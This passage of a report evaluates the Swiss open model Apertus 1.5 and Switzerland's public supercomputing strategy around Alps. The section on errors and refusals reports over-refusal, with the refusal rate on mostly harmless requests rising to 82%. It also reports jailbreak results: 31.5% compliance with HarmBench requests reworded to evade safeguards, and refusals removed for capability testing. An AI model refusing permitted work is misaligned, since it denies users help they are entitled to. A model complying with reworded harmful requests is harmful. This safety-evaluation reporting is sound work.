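Apertus 1.5 scores higher than its predecessor on every benchmark in the table but lower than all three open-weight models, even on questions about Switzerland. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 have less than half as many parameters. Llama 3.3 has the same number, but Meta released it in December 2024. Apertus 1.5 scores 32% on GPQA, where guessing would score 25%. In its model card, *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, the Swiss AI Initiative claims "performance comparable to other models of similar size" for the whole family. For the larger model, this is true of instruction following but little else in the table.

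One explanation is that a truly open project has to do without some data and performs worse as a result, as Leslie Teo of the research programme AI Singapore argues in Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (September 2026). That can only be part of the answer, because OLMo 3.1 is also fully open, has less than half as many parameters, and beats Apertus by about 16 points in both mathematics and programming. Apertus does better on the Swiss questions and slightly better on Global-MMLU, so some of the difference probably comes from spending so much of its training on languages other than English.

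The smaller model compares better with its rivals. It scores 87% on IFEval, against 84% for Qwen3.5-9B, but is far behind in mathematics (51% against 87% on MATH-500). On the twelve multilingual and cultural tests that Xu and colleagues list, its average deficit is about six points, and on Global-MMLU it is 15, although they write that the deficit shrinks to two or three points on such tests.

The smaller model's clearest strength is Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language. The team recruited bilingual raters from among its members and their contacts, and the raters scored translations without knowing which model had written them. For German into Sursilvan, one of the Romansh varieties, the smaller model got 77%, up from 52% for its predecessor. EuroLLM, a European model with 22 billion parameters, got 3.5%. Swiss German dialects remain difficult, with scores of about 30%. The smaller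 model also got worse at some languages. Its score for English into Serbian in Cyrillic script, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference translation, fell from 55 to 8, possibly because the model now writes Serbian in the Latin alphabet.

### Errors, refusals and misuse

Factual reliability has not improved with the other scores. On PreciseWiki, a set of short factual questions, the larger model answers 60% of questions wrongly and 23% correctly, slightly worse than version 1.0 (54% and 27%). The new models are much better at recognising questions about invented things, and decline to answer almost nine in ten of them.

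Post-training also made the models very cautious. The smaller model's refusal rate on a collection of mostly harmless requests that sound dangerous rose from 4% to 82%. Some of those requests do deserve a refusal, so 82% overstates the problem.

This caution offers limited protection. The smaller model complied with 1.3% of direct harmful requests in the HarmBench test, but with 31.5% of those that people had reworded to get around its safeguards. Anyone who has the weights can also train the refusals away. The team therefore removed the refusals from its own release candidates before testing whether the models could help with weapons or child sexual abuse, and also gave these versions to outside testers. Xu and colleagues conclude that the main defence against malicious use is the models' limited capability, with alignment second. If so, that defence will weaken as Apertus becomes more capable.

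### Apertus Mini

Many users can't run even an 8-billion-parameter model cheaply. *LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues, 2026) presents three smaller models for them, with about 0.5, 1.5 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers used distillation, in which a small model learns from the predictions of a large one. They first ran the 8-billion-parameter Apertus on 1.7 trillion tokens and saved the 256 most likely next tokens at every position, with their probabilities, which took 1.5 petabytes of storage. The small models then learned mainly to reproduce those probabilities, which contain more information than the token that actually came next.

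The same saved predictions were used to train all three models, and the whole process took just under 12% of the computation used to train the original 8-billion-parameter model. Before post-training, the 4-billion-parameter version averaged 61.5% on six standard tests, compared with 65.0% for its teacher and 62.1% for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. After post-training, it fell further behind Qwen on multilingual tests, scoring 47% to Qwen's 52%.

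The researchers also released quantized versions, which store each weight with fewer bits. A short round of further distillation recovered most of the quality lost to quantization, and was possible because the original training data is open. The researchers count 24 new checkpoints, including compressed versions of the 8-billion-parameter model, while CSCS (2026) counts 16 models. The company OnPrem.ai compressed the 70-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 to 49 gigabytes, so that it fits on one 96 GB GPU.

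### Who uses it

The Apertus models had 1.8 million downloads by the end of 2025 and over four million by September 2026, though each download does not necessarily represent a user. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the project's community work, told Swissinfo that there were at least 70 deployments outside the project and more than a hundred derivative models.

EPFL researchers used Apertus as one of the base models for MeditronFO, which CSCS calls the first fully open framework for building medical language models. AI Singapore adapted Apertus for a version of SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages, because it needed to know exactly what data the base model had been trained on. Alpha Chat, a prototype chatbot from the international partnership Current AI, runs on Apertus, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*.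 In Basel, journalists at the news site Bajour use Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have changed their position.

The best-documented use of Apertus is translation for the canton of Ticino, whose staff handle confidential documents in Italian, German, Ukrainian and other languages. Before using online translators, they sometimes had to remove names by hand. The local company Artificialy fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model for the canton, which runs it in its own data centre. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes a planned trial with about 100 employees.

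In Artificialy's tests, Apertus scored 90% before fine-tuning and 94% after it, compared with 91.4% for Meta's Llama Scout. Artificialy sells the system, and it compared a tuned Apertus with what seems to have been an untuned Llama. Before tuning, Apertus was 1.4 points behind Llama Scout, a much larger model, which was good enough for a canton that wanted to keep its data on site.

### "Unusable", or a foundation to build on?

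Within weeks of the first release, some users called Apertus "unusable" and said it couldn't answer basic questions. Christian Winkler, a professor in Nuremberg, tried the larger model in *Apertus tested* and found some support for this. The model mixed true and false statements about a German publisher, counted two letters "e" in "strawberry", and produced a text in Ladin that kept repeating itself. Its French was excellent, though, and it translated well into Romansh.

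Lavrovsky answers that Apertus was never meant to rival ChatGPT, and that companies and researchers should adapt it to their own needs. Philippe Cudré-Mauroux, a computer scientist at the University of Fribourg who was not one of the developers, had made the same point soon after the launch in Swissinfo's *Apertus critics "misunderstand" Swiss AI model*.

Ticino's translator and the Romansh results support this defence, since modest further training made the model much more useful for a particular task. The changes from version 1.0 to 1.5 also support it. The larger model's general knowledge improved only a little, but its instruction-following score rose by 23 points, so some of the faults that annoyed the first users came from post-training rather than the base model.

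But Apertus is weak even as a foundation for developers to build on. Before any post-training, the larger Apertus 1.5 averages 58% on reasoning, mathematics and programming, compared with 68% for OLMo 3 32B and 83% for Qwen3.5-27B. A developer who cares only about such tasks would do better to start from one of the others. The team also published its own chat versions, so it was reasonable for people to judge Apertus by chatting with it.

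A better test of Apertus is how it performs as part of a finished product. The Zurich agency Liip runs a chatbot that answers questions about the city from official web pages. One version uses Apertus, and another uses GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* (2026) reports that the share of good answers rose from 40% with Apertus 1.0 to 59% with 1.5, compared with 87% for Luna. Liip also scores faithfulness, which is how closely an answer keeps to the documents found by the search software. Apertus 1.5 scored 0.56, barely higher than Apertus 1.0, and Luna scored 0.84.

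Besides using a different model, the Apertus version has different search software and receives half as much source text as the other version, because Apertus costs Liip about four times as much per token. When someone asked for the mayor's name, the search didn't find it and Apertus 1.5 declined to answer, whereas 1.0 had named the previous mayor. Liip's software at first counted such refusals as unfaithful, which lowered the score. Even so, bad search results better explain a missing answer than an unfaithful one, since a faithful model would keep to whatever documents it received. Liip had not used Apertus in any client project by September 2026.

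So the developers' reply holds for users who need Romansh, a documented origin or full control of their data, and who can afford to adapt the model. For most other purposes, stronger models are also free to download. Artificialy, which prefers Apertus for many translation jobs, says that it trails other open-weight models at tasks with several steps, such as comparing and booking flights. Federico Magnolfi, who leads the company's language work, estimates that version 1.0 was two years behind the best American models when it came out.

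Apertus 2.0 is planned for 2027, according to the project's roadmap. Xu and colleagues say that priorities for the next generation include fixing the wrong answers to short factual questions and the conflict between thinking and tool use.

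## Switzerland's public-compute strategy

Clariden has no budget of its own. CSCS pays for it as part of Alps, mostly with federal money.

### From parliament to Lugano

Every four years the Swiss government asks parliament to approve spending on education, research and innovation. For 2025 to 2028 the Federal Council, the country's cabinet, planned 29.2 billion francs, about 1.3 billion more than in the previous period. To save money, it also cut the contribution to the ETH Domain by 100 million francs in 2025. The ETH Board, which governs the domain, calls the funding insufficient in its statement *ERI Dispatch 2025–2028*.

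The ETH Board uses part of the domain's money for the national strategy for high-performance computing and networking (HPCN), which has a new version for each four-year period. The current one is HPCN-28. The Swiss Science Council's *Synergise. Strategise. Realise* (2026), a report by the government's independent advisers on research policy, traces public funding for Alps through this version and the two before it. ETH Zurich adds an even larger sum from its own budget, which also comes largely from the federal government. CSCS's *Finance & Resources Extract 2025* lists the centre's income for that year:

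| Source | Million francs |
|---|---|
| ETH Zurich | 29.3 |
| ETH Board, HPCN strategy | 19.0 |
| ETH Board, scientific software programme (PASC) | 4.0 |
| State Secretariat for Education, Research and Innovation (SERI), for European projects | 4.5 |
| Collaborations with other institutions | 6.2 |
| Research projects and other income | 2.6 |
| Total | 65.6 |

### What Alps costs

Press reports often put the price of Alps at 100 million francs and its power at 10 megawatts. CSCS confirmed the power figure as the limit for the 10,752 GH200 chips in *The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS)* (VandeVondele, 2025), slides for members of parliament who visited in January 2025.

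The best official evidence for the price is the centre's accounts. CSCS invested 99.1 million francs over the two years in which it installed the GH200 system, 35.8 million in 2023 and 63.3 million in 2024. So 100 million is about right for that stage of Alps, but it isn't an exact purchase price. The total probably includes some storage and building work, and it leaves out the nodes CSCS installed in 2020.

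CSCS also bought at a good time. Its director, Thomas Schulthess, estimated in his part of the slides that Alps would have cost 400 million francs if CSCS had not ordered it in 2020. According to HPCwire, in March 2023 he still expected only about 5,000 Grace Hopper modules, fewer than half the number CSCS eventually installed.

In 2025 the centre spent 65.5 million francs, divided almost equally between investments, staff and other running costs. Electricity cost 10.3 million, half the 20.7 million that CSCS had expected. The forecast, in Schulthess's slides, was for 90 gigawatt-hours at 23 centimes per kilowatt-hour. That is an average draw of just over 10 megawatts, so the forecast seems to have assumed that the machine would run at its limit all year. CSCS must have used less electricity, paid a lower price, or both.

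The same uncertainty affects the cost of training Apertus. *Compliant by design*, an article from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), puts the electricity for the first training run at more than a million francs. The 5 gigawatt-hours estimated by the Apertus team would cost 1.15 million francs at the forecast price and under 600,000 at half that price.

Electricity is a small part of the full cost. CSCS invested an average of 33 million francs a year from 2022 to 2025, and its other expenses in 2025 were about 44 million. Together these come to 77 million francs, or roughly 80 centimes for each of the 94 million GPU-hours that all of Alps could supply in a year. The estimate is rough because it ignores downtime and includes the cost of CSCS's other computers and storage. By this measure, a year of Clariden costs about 34 million francs. The larger Apertus model's 6 million GPU-hours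 cost about 5 million francs, and repeating the run would take 8.8 million GPU-hours and cost about 7 million francs.

### Who may use the machine

Researchers anywhere in the world can apply for free computing time through CSCS's User Lab, where other scientists review the proposals. User Lab researchers used 7.6 million node-hours in 2025. ETH Zurich and EPFL together accounted for 49% and institutions outside Switzerland for 9%.

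The User Lab's figures evidently exclude the Swiss AI Initiative. They include about 132,000 node-hours for computer science, or half a million GPU-hours if all ran on GH200 nodes. Apertus alone used more than ten times that many GPU-hours that year. The two universities' large share of User Lab computing time is therefore in addition to the time their AI projects use.

Other public institutions have agreements with CSCS for their own services. MeteoSwiss, the national weather service, runs its forecasts on Alps, and particle physicists analyse CERN data there. The Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI) runs a whole cluster there. According to PSI's *Merlin-7*, CSCS supplies the basic infrastructure, while PSI staff configure the operating system and manage the software and storage for about 90 research groups.

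CSCS's *An engine for innovation and cutting-edge research in Switzerland* (2026) says that the centre's resources are also open to industry and the private sector, but it mentions free access only for researchers, so companies presumably pay. They can't have paid much in 2025, when all collaborations together brought in less than a tenth of the centre's income. A company needs an academic partner to get a large grant from the Swiss AI Initiative. It can also download Apertus and run it elsewhere, including for commercial purposes.

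### A year of Clariden

The 70-billion-parameter Apertus run took about a seventh of the 42 million GPU-hours that Clariden could supply in a year without interruptions. Real capacity is somewhat lower because nodes fail and need maintenance.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. The larger Apertus 1.0 model took 6.74 × 10²⁴, so most of those Claude models took less than about 15 times as much compute, and some may have taken much less than that.

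A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 85 million GPU-hours at the speed of the Apertus run. That is two years on Clariden, or about eleven months on all of Alps. Switzerland could therefore carry out one such run if it stopped nearly everything else on the machine, including weather forecasts.

But a developer also needs computing time for experiments before a successful training run. Kaplan attributes most of the recent progress in AI to better algorithms, yet calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. An academic group that gets one large run a year can try far fewer ideas than a company, and that limit may matter more than the size of the final run.

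### The case for public ownership

Supporters of Apertus value what people learn by building it. SATW argues that comparing it with ChatGPT misses the point, because the project also trains specialists, and few students elsewhere can work on a modern language model. In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a talk to the Swiss technology industry, Marcel Salathé of EPFL (2026) rated countries' AI talent and computing capacity separately on a scale up to 100. He gave Switzerland 100 for talent, ahead of the United States at 90, but only 50 for computing capacity, where the United States got 100 and China 75. These ratings are his own judgment. If they are roughly right, Switzerland has too little computing capacity for its skilled people, and some will leave for companies that have more. The Science Council's interviews also suggest that AI experts are leaving universities for industry.

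Martin Jaggi, one of the leaders of Apertus, puts more weight on openness and control. In an interview with the Swiss IT company ti&m, he calls commercial systems such as Claude and ChatGPT "black boxes" and presents Apertus as a traceable alternative that an organisation can run on its own computers. He mentions a pilot at the Federal Supreme Court in Lausanne, where confidentiality matters. In *Digitale Souveränität*, Stürmer and Plüss (2025) connect openness and control with ownership of the hardware, because a state with its own supercomputer can train models and publish them, giving others more control over the AI they use.

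There is also a practical argument for using one machine for weather forecasting, science and AI. Netzwoche's *Mehr als ein Supercomputer* (2026), an article by ETH Zurich's news service, compares Alps to an airport with several runways and terminals. Schulthess was surprised by how quickly MeteoSwiss and other European weather services adopted AI, and says they soon had working products with much better forecasts. A weather service that already runs its simulations on Alps can train AI models on the same GPUs, close to its data. CSCS can also move nodes between fields when demand changes, which would be harder with separate machines.

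### The dispute over computing time

Alps was full practically from the start, mainly because of AI and the training of Apertus, Schulthess says in Netzwoche's *Wie das CSCS und Apertus die KI-Zukunft der Schweiz sichern* (2026). Demand for a new supercomputer usually grows over several years. High use is partly good for taxpayers, since idle GPUs lose value without producing anything, but it also means that projects must wait for computing time while others run.

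Oleg Lavrovsky of the Apertus team acknowledged to Swissinfo that people disagree about the project's allocation on Alps. The first large Apertus run used only about 6% of what Alps could supply over a whole year. But at full scale it occupied 4,096 GPUs, or 38% of Alps's GH200 chips, for weeks, so the annual average understates its possible effect on scientists with deadlines during that time.

The Swiss Science Council reports complaints that the Swiss AI Initiative serves the ETH Domain more than the country. The initiative's grants are open to researchers at any Swiss public institution, but this only partly answers the complaints because ETH Zurich and EPFL control the steering committee and ETH Zurich also runs CSCS. The council recommends a new governance structure for CSCS so that it serves researchers throughout Switzerland. It also wants the Federal Council to appoint an independent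 board to plan national computing.

Alps is also ageing, and newer machines have overtaken it. It already combines several generations of processors, and engineers can add new nodes and define another cluster without replacing the whole machine. This design is part of CSCS's answer to ageing and helps with compatibility, but the new chips still cost money.

The hardest objection is that Switzerland may not need to train its own models at all. Several open-weight models are better than Apertus at most tasks, and a canton or court could run one on its own servers, which would keep confidential data in Switzerland just as well. But the canton or court wouldn't have a record of the training data, and Swiss researchers would learn much less about how to build a model.

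Giving up Apertus would save little money on the present machine. CSCS has already paid for the chips, so cancelling a training run like the first would directly save around a million francs of electricity, though it would also free millions of GPU-hours for other scientists. The objection is much stronger for buying the next machine. A government that mainly wants good AI services for its offices would probably get better value from a smaller system that runs existing models. A large training cluster is easier to justify if the government wants research and expertise.

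The Science Council began its study by asking whether commercial cloud services would be enough. It found that universities prefer to keep computing in-house because of cost, privacy and sovereignty. It recommended a publicly funded system with several levels, from local computing centres to international supercomputers, so that researchers would use the largest machines only when they needed them.

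### Sovereign but not autonomous

Schulthess argues that Switzerland can be digitally sovereign but not autonomous. Alps supports this argument. CSCS controls the building, the electricity supply and the allocation of computing time, and Swiss law applies to the data. But HPE, which built the machine, and NVIDIA, which designed its GPUs, are both American companies.

A skilled owner can fix much of a foreign-built system, but not all of it. During the Apertus run, CSCS engineers repaired a Linux fault themselves, while they could only work around a GPU memory problem until NVIDIA released a new driver.

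Switzerland has no prospect of making such chips itself. Netzwoche's *EPFL und CSEM bauen gemeinsame Infrastruktur für Halbleiter auf* (2026) describes a planned facility for taking chips from prototype to small production runs. Even this facility depends on an American company, Lockheed Martin, which is providing 48 million francs as part of the compensation deals for Switzerland's purchase of F-35 fighter jets.

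Owning the machine still gives some protection. In a submission on Switzerland's cyber strategy, the foundation ICT4Peace (2026) warns that a single foreign jurisdiction can cut off access to an American provider's services at short notice, for reasons unrelated to the user. Such a decision could stop a cloud service within hours. The GH200 chips in Lugano would presumably keep working, though CSCS might lose spare parts, driver updates and technical support. CSCS would have time to look for alternatives, and anyone who had downloaded Apertus could keep using it.

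A ban on new chips would be more serious, and in January 2025 the US Commerce Department came close to imposing a limit. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion would have allowed 18 allies, including Germany, France and Italy, to buy advanced AI chips almost freely. Switzerland, like most countries, would have faced a ceiling of about 50,000 H100-class chips for 2025 to 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved data-centre operators. The department announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies would have had to comply with most of it.

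All the GH200 hardware for Alps had arrived by June 2024, before the US government's January 2025 rule restricting chip exports. SATW says that Switzerland was lucky to have bought its chips in time, but the rule would not have ruled out a machine like Alps, whose 10,752 chips would have used about a fifth of the national ceiling. The greater problem was political, because Switzerland would have needed American permission for its next large purchase while its neighbours Germany, France and Italy would not, and Swiss officials had no say in which countries were exempt.

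Working with other European countries would ease some of these limits but add another dependence. In Swissinfo's *Swiss supercomputing chief advocates overseas relocation of data centre*, Schulthess says Switzerland will never have data centres of several hundred megawatts like those of Microsoft or Google. CSCS now has a power supply of 11 megawatts, which it could expand to 25. He wants to put more capacity in northern Europe, where hydroelectric power is plentiful, and use Switzerland for innovative pilot projects.

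The model is LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland that Switzerland helps to fund. One Swiss astrophysics project won 22 million GPU-hours there, as many as Clariden provides in half a year, though the two machines use different chips. Schulthess also complained that Switzerland could no longer participate fully in LUMI after it broke off talks with the EU on a framework agreement. Ties with the EU have since improved in at least one respect. In 2025, SERI gave CSCS 3 million francs, twice what it paid for LUMI, for HEARTS, a Swiss link to the EU's network of AI computing centres.

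### The commercial machine near Basel

In June 2026, the Swiss cloud company Phoeniqs and its partners opened an AI supercomputer in Arlesheim, near Basel. Companies, researchers and public bodies can rent time on it under Swiss law, without sending their data abroad. Netzwoche's *KI-Supercomputer im Baselbiet nimmt Betrieb auf* (2026) reports that the machine has 192 NVIDIA H100 GPUs and that Phoeniqs calls it the most powerful commercial AI supercomputer in Switzerland.

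The Arlesheim machine's 192 GPUs are 4% of the number in Clariden. They are H100s, which belong to the same generation as the GPUs in Clariden's GH200s. If the two were equally fast, the Arlesheim machine would need about three and a half years for the 6 million GPU-hours of the larger Apertus run. It is far better suited to adapting already trained models and running them for customers. In *KI-Rechenleistung made in Switzerland*, Bühlmann mentions drug research, robotics and predictive maintenance of factory equipment as possible uses. He puts the available power at about 3 megawatts, many times what 192 GPUs need, so the operators probably have room to expand.

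Clariden and the Arlesheim machine are both described as serving Swiss sovereignty, but their uses overlap less than that suggests. A hospital running a chatbot needs a service that stays up, which Clariden's queues can't offer. A university training a large model from scratch needs thousands of GPUs at once. The Arlesheim machine does weaken one argument for a public supercomputer, since it shows that a private company can also keep sensitive data in Switzerland. It doesn't reduce dependence on American suppliers, because NVIDIA, IBM and Dell provided the technology.

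### After 2028

HPCN-28 ends in 2028, and neither CSCS nor the Federal Council appears to have announced a successor to Alps by early December 2026. The Science Council left open whether Alps and the Swiss AI Initiative should still be funded in their present form from 2029 to 2032. It wants the government to declare academic computing a national task with long-term funding, because short-term grants can't support machines that need years of planning and staff.

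A successor would probably go through much the same approval process as Alps. For the 2023 plan, the ETH Board first selected proposals from its own institutions, and the Swiss National Science Foundation then examined them (SERI, 2023). For 2029 to 2032, the ETH Board will again choose among the ETH Domain's projects (SERI, 2025). Funding must come from outside sources or from within the domain's federal spending limit, so a new supercomputer would compete with the universities' other needs.

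The competition could be difficult. Schulthess estimated that replacing Alps with the same hardware at early-2025 prices would have cost 400 million francs, which is three times what CSCS invested from 2022 to 2025 and equal to 21 years of the ETH Board's contribution for HPCN at its 2025 level. A future machine need not be a copy, and newer chips do more work for the same money, but CSCS is unlikely to get another bargain like its 2020 order.

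In August 2026 the Swiss government chose innovation and the responsible use of AI as the themes for an international AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat bestimmt Delegierte für Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the expected cost at about 6 million francs. The government's announcement included no money for computing. Salathé expects Switzerland's computing score to remain at 50 in the coming years while that of the EU and Britain rises from 45 to 55.
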